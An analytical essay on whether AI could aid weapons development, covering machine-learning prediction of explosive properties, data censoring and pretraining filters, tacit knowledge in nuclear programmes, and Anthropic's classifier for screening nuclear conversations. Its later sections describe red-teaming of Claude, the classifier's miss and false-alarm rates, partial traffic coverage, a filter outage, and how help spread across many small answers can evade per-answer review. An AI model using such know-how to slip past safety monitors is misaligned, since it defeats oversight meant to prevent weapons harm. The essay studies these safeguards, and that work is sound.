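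Explosives and propellants are energetic materials, substances that release stored chemical energy quickly. Testing them is expensive and dangerous, so prediction is attractive, as Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine-learning-driven QSPR models for energetic molecules*. The same expense and danger limit the data available to train the models. Reviews from China also describe this shortage. *Data Optimization Strategies for Machine Learning of Energetic Materials* (2025) calls for common data standards and automated experiments. Dou, Zhao and He (2026), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Synthesis of Energetic Materials*, list three problems: scarce and inconsistent data, a lack of frameworks for evaluating safety, and too little experimental checking of predictions.

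In *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models*, Glomsrud, Bynke and colleagues (2026) at Norway's defence research establishment compared how well several kinds of model predict three properties.

| Property | Compounds in the dataset | Typical error of the best model | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to impact | 516 | A factor of about 1.9 | 69% |
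| Decomposition temperature | 565 | About 49 °C | 70% |
| Crystal density | 12,792 | About 0.03 g/cm³ | 97% |

These were the best results yet published for each dataset, but the first two errors are large. A chemist deciding whether a new compound is safe to handle could not rely on a sensitivity figure that is typically wrong by nearly a factor of two. The sensitivity data also lack variety, because more than half of the 1,533 measurements come from five well-known explosives. When Glomsrud and colleagues held each of those five out of the training data in turn, the model's predictions agreed well with the measurements for three but overestimated the sensitivity of the other two.

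Density is much easier to predict because crystallographers have published so many measurements. Only about 9 percent of the compounds in that dataset contain the chemical groups typical of explosives, so the model learned mostly from ordinary chemistry. Withholding data on explosives may therefore do little to limit such models.

A model can also calculate some properties without new measurements. In *Machine Learning Densities, Detonation Velocities, and Formation Enthalpies of Energetic Materials*, Kimber, Mattock and colleagues (2025) used quantum-chemical calculations as inputs to models of these three properties. Some of the team work at Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory. They found that detonation velocity could be predicted almost as well from computed inputs alone as from experimental ones. The small datasets therefore limit today's models but are not a permanent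 barrier, and a superintelligent answerer might calculate much of what chemists now have to measure.

### From a predicted material to a usable one

Predicted materials can fail because most simulations assume a perfectly regular crystal, while in real crystals similar elements often swap places. A team led from Bayreuth trained a model to recognise materials where this is likely and applied it to several databases of promising candidates. In one database, the model flagged more than 80 percent of the candidates, according to the University of Bayreuth's *New Study Reveals Limitations of AI-Based Material Prediction* (2025). The flagged materials might still be useful, but their properties could differ markedly from the predictions.

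Other materials are hard to make at all. The review *Machine Learning for Designing Perovskites and Perovskite‐Inspired Solar Materials* notes that many compounds with good predicted stability remain unmade because the starting materials are incompatible or the reactions too complex. Models can estimate whether a material can be made, with reported accuracies of 75 to 88 percent. However, their training data include successes but no confirmed failures, so a sample of untried materials has to stand in for the failures.

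Data on how to make materials are scarcer still. Synthesis databases for inorganic materials rarely exceed a few thousand entries, according to *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials*, which also cites a model whose predicted processing temperatures were off by about 140 °C on average. *Zero-dimensional anodes across monovalent and multivalent batteries* reports that one AI project predicted 2.2 million stable structures, of which laboratories had already made 736, or about 0.03 percent. The share is this small mostly because few of the structures have been tried, which shows how much faster prediction is than laboratory work. *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) concludes that AI will produce real materials only in combination with deep chemical insight.

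These examples come mainly from batteries and solar cells, where a failed experiment usually wastes only time and money. The gap is probably wider for explosives. Chemists must work with tiny samples at first, and a compound that performs well in milligram amounts may be too dangerous or expensive to make by the tonne. It also has to survive years of storage and rough transport.

### What a better explosive would change

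The strength of chemical bonds limits how powerful a new chemical explosive could be, so none could exceed existing ones by anywhere near the margin between nuclear weapons and TNT. According to the textbook chapter, a modern high explosive has about 1.6 times the energy of TNT per gram, and uranium-235 has 30 million times. A better explosive also could not replace fissile material.

States could nevertheless use modest improvements, such as a lighter warhead or a munition less likely to explode in a fire. Better propellants may matter more. *Machine Learning-Driven Discovery of High-Performance Solid Propellants* (2025) claims a gain in rocket range of up to 45 percent, which would interest any government that has warheads and wants to deliver them farther. But British and Norwegian defence laboratories are involved in this research, so some states already do it themselves. An answerer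 would speed up work that these states can already pursue without it.

A new explosive is much less useful to a small group. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) describes chemical misuse as a series of barriers. An attacker has to choose a method, design or select a substance, obtain the ingredients, make enough of it, test it and use it. The paper sorts attackers into ordinary people, committed groups with some equipment, and states. Predicting a better molecule helps only with design, and a group that can choose a known explosive doesn't need to design one. An untried compound would probably also be harder to make and more likely to kill its makers than a known one.

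In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022) made a similar point about chemical weapons, calling the fear raised by a machine-learning experiment unreasonable because enough of these weapons already exist. Fabio Urbina and colleagues had reported in 2022 that they reversed a drug-discovery model so that it favoured toxicity. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents, though nobody tested whether the new ones were as toxic as predicted.

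His argument applies at least as well to explosives, but only to inventing new ones. Practical advice on producing a known explosive would help with a later step, where small groups are more likely to fail. So the added risk from better property prediction seems modest for states and very small for everyone else. Questions about manufacture need much more caution.

### Censoring chemical data

Developers can block dangerous questions or train a model to refuse them, but neither helps if someone downloads a dataset and trains a separate model. Campbell and colleagues therefore propose altering the data before anyone shares it. Their method is meant to make a model trained on the data predict poorly for sensitive compounds but still predict well for the rest.

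Each entry in a dataset pairs a molecule with a measured property. The owner sets a threshold and flags every entry whose measurement is above it. The owner can then delete the flagged entries, add random errors to their measurements, or corrupt the molecules themselves. Random errors can't be added to a molecule's structure because it isn't a number, so the owner instead replaces each flagged molecule with a different one and keeps the original measurement. A less similar replacement adds more noise.

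The two kinds of noise have different effects. Random errors in y scatter the data around the true relationship, and a model with enough examples can average them out. Errors in x flatten the relationship. In the simplest case, a straight line, the fitted slope shrinks by the factor

V / (V + N),

where V is the natural variance of x and N is the variance of the added noise. If the two are equal, the slope halves, and a compound whose property is far above average appears to be only half as far above it. More data would not correct this.

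Campbell and colleagues tested the method on lipophilicity, a harmless property that describes whether a molecule prefers an oily liquid to water. They measured accuracy by how well the model ranked molecules it had not seen. These are the losses with the strongest noise in x:

| Share of data flagged | Accuracy lost on flagged molecules | Accuracy lost on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 12% |
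| 50% | 77% | 38% |
| 90% | 113% | 60% |

A loss of 100 percent means that the model ranked the molecules no better than chance, and a loss above 100 percent means that it ranked them slightly worse than chance. The method works well when a small part of the data is sensitive, but it makes the model's ranking much worse when most of the data is.

Deleting the flagged entries did not reduce the model's accuracy on them when they made up 10 or 50 percent of the data, because the model could extrapolate from the remaining molecules. This reversed a finding in the first version of the paper, where Campbell, Herington and White (2023) wrote that deletion "seems to be an effective baseline". Even the new results are less one-sided than the conclusion suggests, since the settings that gave reasonable protection and kept the data reasonably useful included some that used noise and others that used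 deletion. The main difference was that the effects of deletion were harder to predict.

The researchers also simulated an attack by further training each censored model on some accurate sensitive data. When half the dataset was flagged, noise in x resisted the attack clearly better than the alternatives, as long as the attacker had no more than half of the sensitive data. When 90 percent was flagged, every method failed once the attacker had about a tenth of the sensitive data.

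The method would suit some explosives datasets much better than others. About 9 percent of the compounds in the density dataset that the Norwegian team used look energetic, which is close to the favourable case. Every compound in the sensitivity dataset is energetic, so there is almost nothing harmless to preserve. That dataset is also already public, and adding noise now would not affect existing copies.

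A more serious objection is that censored data could endanger chemists. Noise in x makes extreme compounds look ordinary, so a chemist might conclude that a dangerously sensitive material was safe to handle. Campbell and colleagues recognise a similar problem with toxicity, where accurate predictions help prevent accidental harm. They also accept that a state could produce its own data, and aim only to hinder people with fewer resources.

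### Filtering what language models read

Deletion has worked better in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for text related to biological threats that picks out documents using a list of suspect terms, then uses a trained classifier to decide which of them to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in and found that removing individual tokens (words or parts of words) damaged other abilities less than removing whole documents. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. In the largest model, it slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing effort.

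Filtering also resists later tampering better than "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after the main training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by adding training steps that made the model worse at medical text. In a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, restoring the knowledge then took more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of test to protein models, comparing filtered and unfiltered versions by the computation needed to restore what filtering removed.

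Another objection is political. *Position* (2026) argues that censors could use the same tools, since a filter that can recognise abstract concepts can remove viewpoints as easily as hazards. A narrow filter for explosives data would be of little use to censors, but the technique behind it is general.

Deleting data probably works better for language models because much of what they know about medicine consists of facts that somebody wrote down. A model that predicts a chemical property can infer the missing values from similar molecules. A superintelligent answerer might be able to both recall written facts and infer missing ones. Filtering could keep it from reading a recipe, but it could still work out a compound's density or heat of formation from the ordinary chemistry it would need to know to be useful.

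## Skilled people, 3D printing and whether the bomb could be forgotten

Filtering a model's training data removes only knowledge that somebody wrote down. Weapons builders have also relied on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from skilled colleagues. If that knowledge is essential and nobody can put it into words, a government can't get it from stolen documents or by asking a model. It could also be lost for good once the people who have it die.

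The usual definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge come from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh. As Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes them, explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols and copied impersonally, while tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Tacit knowledge includes skills that could be written down but haven't been, which an AI might supply, and skills that can't be learned from any text.

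### The uninvention argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in a 1995 paper, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. They accept that the physics in textbooks would survive anything short of social catastrophe. But they argue that if everyone stopped designing and building the weapons for about two generations, the practical skill would die with the people who had it. Later builders might have the old diagrams, and even some old weapons, and still have to reinvent them because they couldn't copy them. Archaeologists who have taught themselves to make Stone Age tools are in a similar position. They have plenty of ancient tools to study, but had to work out a technique by practising and can't be sure it is the original one.

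Some of the evidence comes from the first bomb project. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the theoretical work needed about six people. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries, but less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised a colleague not to join, because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the material was available. The one serious surprise in the physics came in 1944, when plutonium from reactors turned out to behave differently from the first laboratory samples and Los Alamos had to abandon one of its planned weapons. But many of the extra people were working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

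The sociologists also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer codes only approximate what happens, and that newcomers learn to judge when to trust a code by working beside experienced designers. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Dennis says that only about 50 people in the United States had this judgment even at the height of the Cold War, and that turning an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer takes roughly ten years.

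The third body of evidence is how long later programmes took.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb | Tried to copy an earlier design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 3 | No |

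The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for it. Stalin gave the project the highest priority, yet copying the bomb took slightly longer than developing the original. When Yuli Khariton, the head of the design team, asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

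About twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, an advantage the Soviet Union lacked. They wrote down what they remembered, hoping to avoid repeating the work. But nobody in the group had seen every part of the project, and knowing what the finished product looked like didn't tell them how to make it. In 1944 British planners expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on weapons alone, and the team had been unable to keep to the American design.

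### How strong is the evidence?

The times in the table are weaker evidence than they look because every country listed had to produce its own fissile material as well as design a weapon, and nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. The United States also spent more than the other countries, and did so in wartime. Even if the Soviet team had followed Fuchs's description without difficulty, it would still have needed years to build reactors and a plutonium separation plant. MacKenzie acknowledges this problem and draws no conclusion about how long a design takes.

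The second US weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, in 1952, is one case that separates the two tasks. Livermore could use the national stock of fissile material, and staff with the right clearances could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, one so badly that it left the test tower standing, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried something different from Los Alamos, so its failures are weak evidence about whether it could have copied a proven design. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, although none of those countries had a laboratory like Los Alamos to draw on. The sociologists themselves count this record against the strongest version of their view.

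Pakistan might be a better case for them. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a complete, tested design, and that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master part of it. But the account comes from unnamed officials describing a secret programme.

The designers' testimony may also be self-interested. In the early 1990s many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that only experience can be trusted was convenient for people who wanted to keep testing. MacKenzie replies that the minority who favoured a ban also believed in tacit knowledge, as did the laboratories' computing specialists, who had a professional interest in saying that the codes were enough. This is a good answer to the charge of self-interest, but it doesn't address another difficulty, which is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated modern weapons, where small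 errors matter more than in a crude one.

The sociologists also concede that civilian nuclear power can teach some of the same skills, and that no later government would have to wonder whether the effort was hopeless, because everyone now knows that the weapons work. They accept that moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb may depend less on tacit knowledge, since three of the four countries that followed the United States did it faster. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, adds that their research does not rule out somebody building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts.

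The claim is narrower than "uninvention" suggests. Governments probably can't copy a weapon from documents alone, and after a long gap they would probably have to repeat much of the original effort. The sociologists compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction because it slows a weapons programme and gives others time to notice. They still consider control of fissile material key, and they think lasting disarmament would also require governments to lose interest in having the weapons.

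Dennis reaches much the same position by looking at intelligence work. A programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at the start, costs more and takes longer, but it doesn't stop. He also shows that machines can take over work that once required skill. When biologists began copying DNA with a technique called PCR, each laboratory relied on the one technician who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Any estimate of how much skill a weapons programme needs therefore goes out of date as suppliers build more of that skill into ordinary equipment.

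Before 1991, Iraq bought much of what it wanted from Western companies, collected the published research and obtained relevant software, but after some fifteen years it still had no nuclear weapon. An Israeli air raid in 1981 explains part of the delay, but according to MacKenzie the main weakness was a shortage of skilled people to use what the country had bought.

### What happens when practice stops

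No established nuclear power has disarmed, so the closest evidence comes from skills that these countries stopped using. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused nuclear testing in 1958. During the three-year pause, experienced American staff left and their younger colleagues came to trust computer codes more. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

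Ritchie (2023) looks at the much longer pause that followed the last American test in 1992 in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. President Clinton's administration required the Energy Department to stay ready to resume testing within two to three years. The department held exercises and kept a list of retired staff it could call on. But by 2021 a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote that "there is essentially no test readiness" and that the whole process would need reinventing, whether the country wanted one test or many.

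The Energy Department was more optimistic. In 2017 it planned on six to ten months for a simple test, with some rules waived, and five years for a test to develop a new capability. The view of Geoffrey Steeves of the US Air Force, whom Ritchie also cites, is closer to Hopkins's. He counts fifteen specialities that an underground test requires and argues that the country lacks the expertise to combine them. If Hopkins and Steeves are right, a rich government that was trying to preserve a skill lost much of it within thirty years.

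Ritchie uses this history to rethink disarmament. He treats a country's nuclear arsenal as the product of a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. In weak decline, production stops but the parts of the system remain, so a government can restart it fairly easily. In strong decline, the parts decay as plants close, specialists retire, and officials stop thinking of the weapons as normal. On this view, disarmament is a matter of degree, and Ritchie accepts that no process could be guaranteed to stop a government willing to make any sacrifice to rearm.

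He also draws on a 2012 study by Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke, who describe how the American weapons system avoided this fate after testing ended, through a process they call repair. The laboratories got new facilities, reorganised their research around simulation, and adopted "stockpile stewardship" as a new description of their purpose. Sims and Henke emphasise how much work went into keeping a set of warheads more or less unchanged. This supports the claim that weapons knowledge needs upkeep, though it also shows that a government with enough money can maintain that knowledge in a new form.

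A system that answers technical questions would make the bomb harder to forget. It would remain available after human experts retired, and it could reconstruct much of the lost explicit knowledge from general physics and engineering, even if governments had destroyed their archives. Skills that exist only in people would still disappear, but a disarmed world with such a system could not count on two generations without weapons work to erase as much knowledge as MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped.

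### 3D printing as a test

About a decade ago, some analysts expected 3D printing to make craft skill unnecessary. A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers by following a digital file, which contains both the shape and the instructions for the machine. The file might therefore include a skilled machinist's knowledge, and someone could email it across a border without a customs check.

Volpe and Kroenig (2015), in *3-D Printing the Bomb?*, warned that 3D printing could make nuclear weapons easier for states to build and harder for other governments to detect and stop. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) thought that over the following decade, as the nuclear industry adopted printing, smuggling networks might get round export controls and the line between permitted and prohibited work at civilian sites would blur further.

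The nuclear industry has adopted 3D printing. In 2017 a Slovenian power reactor received a printed replacement part whose makers did not have the original drawings, according to the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. This helps plants whose suppliers have gone out of business, but it worries export officials, who have less influence over a buyer that no longer needs the supplier. Stimson adds that existing controls cover printing mainly where it overlaps with other technologies, which leaves gaps, and that thieves can steal design files. But it also says printers could be of some use to inspectors, because a well-secured printer keeps a detailed record of everything it makes.

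Much of the doubt comes from Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. A technology has to pass through several stages before it changes who can build a bomb. People have to get access to it, learn to use it routinely and fit it into an existing programme, while other governments respond. Most accounts of new dangers consider only access. 3D printing still requires some manual work before and after the machine runs, and people know less about how a printed part will behave than about one made conventionally. Montgomery therefore expects printing to help countries with advanced weapons programmes more than newcomers.

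Printing also does not necessarily hide a programme. An enrichment hall full of printed equipment gives off as much heat as any other. Unusual orders for the raw material can alert intelligence agencies, and an intercepted file is good evidence of what its owner intends.

Montgomery's main historical case is A.Q. Khan's network, which should have spread centrifuge technology easily but had trouble doing so. Khan took his plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company that had already abandoned the design. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they left out the reasons for the design choices. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to get its machine right, while countries that developed their own simpler ones averaged two. Khan's customers had the same trouble. Because they all used the same parts, Western intelligence agencies could also learn what to look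 for, and in 2003 they followed a shipment for Libya from the factory to the ship.

Montgomery's conclusion from this, that the spread of centrifuges was on balance a success for non-proliferation, is hard to accept. Pakistan got its bomb. Iran started with a poor machine, recognised this and designed better ones. North Korea chose the best design on offer, was probably making its own parts by 2009 and now has a larger stockpile as a result, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium. The comparison of six years with two is also flawed, as Montgomery partly admits, because governments that look for foreign help are often the ones least able to manage without it, so they might have been slow anyway. The case shows convincingly that plans don't bring skill with them, but it doesn't show that the plans did no harm.

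Montgomery also writes that there is no evidence so far that printing has increased the risk of proliferation, but this claim rests on a 2017 study, so it doesn't cover later developments. The period covered by the Carnegie forecast ends in about a year. People feared that printing would aid proliferation because they thought a digital file could replace a craftsman, but users of the printers still need a fair amount of skill.

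Montgomery favours something like tighter export controls on the most capable printers as a precaution. However, a new control also shows other governments that the machine is strategically valuable, and may encourage them to build their own where nobody can watch, a drawback Montgomery acknowledges.

### Can an AI pass on skill?

Unlike a 3D printer, which only follows a file, an AI can try to explain why earlier attempts failed. Allison and Herzog think this makes language models different from earlier technologies. In their worst case, leading systems could rival weapons design teams within a few years, especially by shortening the time it takes to acquire tacit knowledge. They also expect no shortage of investment. Hardly anyone would pay for software that only helped with weapons, but companies compete to make general models better at all of science, and some of that ability carries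 over to weapons work.

To show that countries can absorb a new technology quickly, they point to Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the military drone force. The example is better evidence against their argument, because the racers already had the practical skill the army needed from years of flying and crashing real drones. Using a chatbot provides no comparable practice in engineering.

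Montgomery says little about whether AI could teach unwritten skills, and discusses it mostly as a tool for spotting weapons programmes. His doubt follows from his general argument about organisations. He based that argument on hardware and blueprints, which can't answer questions. Khan's customers might have done better if they could have asked someone why a dimension mattered.

The more recent *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2026) draws on a year-long technical study of how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI does not yet amount to a revolution in proliferation but needs careful attention. The "yet" is important because models have improved a great deal since they published in January 2026.

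The disagreement is easier to handle when tacit knowledge is divided into types. The sociologist Harry Collins, whose categories Ritchie mentions, distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational knowledge is what people could explain but don't, whether because it is secret, because it seems too obvious to mention, or because nobody has asked. The reasons missing from Khan's plans were of this sort. An AI that understood the engineering well enough could work out many of them, and a superintelligent one might supply nearly all. A large share of what historians have called tacit knowledge was probably relational, though nobody has measured it.

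Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as a welder's steady hand or the ability to hear that a pump is running badly. Reading helps a little. An AI could coach a learner, perhaps very well if the learner described each attempt or sent pictures, but the learner would still have to practise on real equipment. Manufacturers can sometimes remove the need for such skill by building it into a machine, as they did with PCR. An answerer might design that machine, but somebody would still have to make it.

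Collective knowledge belongs to a group that has learned to work together. Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programmes competed with each other, and almost nobody supervised Khan. Pakistan had access to good management advice. An answerer could offer better advice, but it could not make rival officials follow it.

Some facts can also be learned only by trying. Batches of material differ slightly, suppliers change, and each machine has its own faults. No answerer, however intelligent, could know these things in advance, because they depend on objects it has never measured. Its advice could still reduce the number of failures. Suppose each attempt at a difficult step takes three months and has a one in ten chance of working. A team that learned nothing from its failures would need ten attempts on average, or two and a half years. If advice raised the chance to one in four, the team would need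 four attempts on average, or one year, and three of those attempts would still fail.

### Evidence that would settle it

Written exams can't settle the matter, because they test explicit knowledge. Someone could read a model's correct answers to every question about riding a bicycle and still be unable to ride one.

A better test would give people something hard but harmless to build. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, could read everything its inventor's group at Berkeley had published. Dennis reports that only people who had already built one could build another elsewhere, so laboratories hired Berkeley graduates. Researchers could pick a modern instrument that is also reputed to be hard to build from publications alone, and recruit teams with no experience of it. Some teams would get the published literature, some the literature and an AI,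 and some an experienced visitor. Allison and Herzog would be largely right if the teams with the AI did about as well as those with the visitor, while the sceptics would be largely right if the AI teams did only about as well as those with the literature alone.

Such a trial would have to last months and assess finished instruments rather than plans. It should include professional engineers as well as novices, since a government would use professionals. Even then, it would test only one team on one instrument, whereas a weapons programme needs many teams whose work fits together. Ordinary industry could supply some of the missing evidence. If companies with good AI began opening complicated factories without hiring anyone who had run one before, that would strongly suggest that the skill had become explicit.

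Governments' recruitment is another clue to whether weapons programmes still need skilled people. Dennis thinks Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor, which suggests that it valued a person over documents. If states with secret programmes stopped looking for such people, they might have found a substitute, but outsiders would probably learn of this late, if at all.

### An adviser with no hands

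An adviser that could explain anything but do no physical work would be most useful to people who already had laboratories, materials and some experience, because they could try its suggestions, see what happened and ask again. A small group without equipment could learn a lot from it, but couldn't start the work and so would have no results to report.

An answerer would mainly save a capable state time, which would leave other governments less time to respond. Dennis values the slow acquisition of skill because it gives analysts and diplomats a chance to act, and halving that period would halve the warning. The answerer might also give the state a single adviser that knew every speciality involved, which no previous programme had.

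The gain would be smaller if users trusted the answers too much. During the pause in testing after 1958, confidence in the American computer codes rose as the people who knew the codes' limits left. A new programme that relied on such answers might have nobody able to notice a mistake. A cautious government would know that and still want its own experienced staff.

The form of the conversation matters as well as its subject. A general explanation of a process resembles a textbook. Troubleshooting, where a user describes what went wrong and asks what to change, is more like working with an experienced colleague, and it supplies the part of skill that books leave out. Each answer might look minor, since it could concern only a leak or a bad reading, so a developer who judged the answers one at a time could miss most of the help the user received.

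## How nuclear questions put to AI are screened today

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens whole conversations about nuclear subjects rather than single answers. It uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to separate concerning conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic built the classifier with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories and announced it in August 2025.

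### Building a filter without sharing secrets

NNSA experts first spent a year red-teaming Claude, trying to get it to reveal dangerous nuclear information. They began with Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic did not disclose what they found.

The experts then drew up a list of indicators that distinguish possible weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it, and the staff turned it into a classifier.

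Testing the classifier required correctly labelled conversations. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA could hand over real examples, because Anthropic had to protect its users' data and the NNSA had to protect its secrets. According to Anthropic, the company generated artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, based on examples from the NNSA. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

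In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and passed the other 5.2 percent as benign. It flagged none of the harmless prompts, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct overall. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported the 5.2 percent figure the wrong way round and then corrected it.

The test produced no false alarms, but it included few harmless prompts, so this is limited evidence that false alarms are rare. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* puts the total at more than 300 prompts. All the errors were missed harmful prompts. They made up 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the harmful ones, so about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, that leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless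 conversations would still have about a 45 percent chance of flagging none of those 80.

Anthropic also did not say whether the final scores came from prompts it had already used to adjust the classifier. If they did, the classifier would probably do somewhat worse on new prompts.

### Why most alarms can be false

A small false-positive rate matters a great deal when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a fraction h of conversations are harmful, the classifier detects a fraction D of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction F of the rest. The share of flagged conversations that are really harmful is

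Dh / (Dh + F(1 − h)).

The traffic figures in this example are invented. Suppose people have a million conversations with an AI about nuclear subjects in a month, and 100 are harmful. If the classifier checks them all and detects 94.8 percent of the harmful ones, it finds about 95. The number of false alarms depends on F.

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Harmful conversations found | Share of flags that are really harmful |
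|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 95 | About 1% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 95 | About 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 95 | About 49% |

With a 1 percent false-positive rate, reviewers would read more than 100 flagged conversations to find a harmful one. If the classifier missed half as many harmful conversations, it would catch only two or three more a month. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would save reviewers from reading about 9,000 harmless ones.

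The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic began using it on real conversations. When events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second Anthropic tool, called hierarchical summarization, reviews several flagged conversations together. With that extra context, it correctly identified these as harmless.

A second check of this kind can help a lot. In the invented example, if it cleared 99 percent of the 10,000 false alarms and kept all the true ones, reviewers would have about 100 false alarms and 95 harmful conversations left. But the news episode shows that the false-positive rate can rise suddenly when millions of people become curious about the same subject, and a set of prompts written months earlier can't measure that.

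In the one success Anthropic reports from real use, the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of the company's own red-teamers entered during routine tests, without knowing it was running. This is encouraging, but unlike a weapons engineer, the testers had no reason to be discreet. The true miss rate is unknown because nobody can count the harmful conversations that went unnoticed.

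A classifier can also flag only the conversations it checks. In August 2025 Anthropic described this classifier as an experimental addition that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic", but did not give the percentage. If it checked a random tenth of conversations, it would find about nine or ten of the 100 harmful ones in the example. Screens meant to cover everything can also have gaps. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on one stream of contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

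### Does Claude know anything worth hiding?

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and co-wrote the AI Now Institute's report on AI in nuclear licensing, thinks Anthropic's effort to screen nuclear questions is a magic trick and security theatre. According to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*, she reasons that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

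Her argument also affects how to interpret the NNSA's tests. If experts spent a year questioning a model that contained no secrets, their failure to extract any would tell them little about how effective their questions were.

Anthropic's announcement partly answers this. The company says it needs to watch for dangerous technical knowledge as models become more capable, so it is preparing for later models as well as screening the present one. It also planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Preparing early is reasonable, since the classifier took more than a year to build. But none of this shows that the classifier is blocking any dangerous knowledge today. Outsiders would need the NNSA's findings to judge that, and those are secret.

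Khlaaf's premise is sound for facts that exist only in closed archives, such as measurements from nuclear tests, because a model can't reproduce data it was never given. The premise could fail if reactor companies gave AI providers sensitive designs to train on, a danger her own report describes. It is also weaker for ideas that a capable reader could work out from published physics, which people have done before and for which US law has a rule.

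### Secret from the moment of creation

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons, called restricted data, is classified from the moment it comes into existence, even if the person who creates it has never seen a secret document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Most other information is open until a government official classifies it.

Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that someone who communicates restricted data can go to prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe the data will be used to injure it. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

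The government did this in 1979, after the writer Howard Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had used public sources, but the government argued that the danger lay in explaining concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A federal judge, with some reluctance, issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

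The government dropped the case before a final ruling, after a Wisconsin newspaper published similar information that September. *The Progressive* printed the article in November. The injunction had delayed the article by several months but had not kept the information secret.

Zhang and Henderson, of Princeton University, think the same reasoning could apply to AI. A model that combined public facts into a weapon design might be communicating restricted data, and they see "a high chance" that the law would hold it liable. Intent might not be an obstacle because, in their reading, the judge in 1979 more or less inferred the magazine's state of mind from the harm the article could do. A prosecutor could also use AI companies' public warnings that their models may come to pose nuclear risks to show that the companies had reason to expect the harm.

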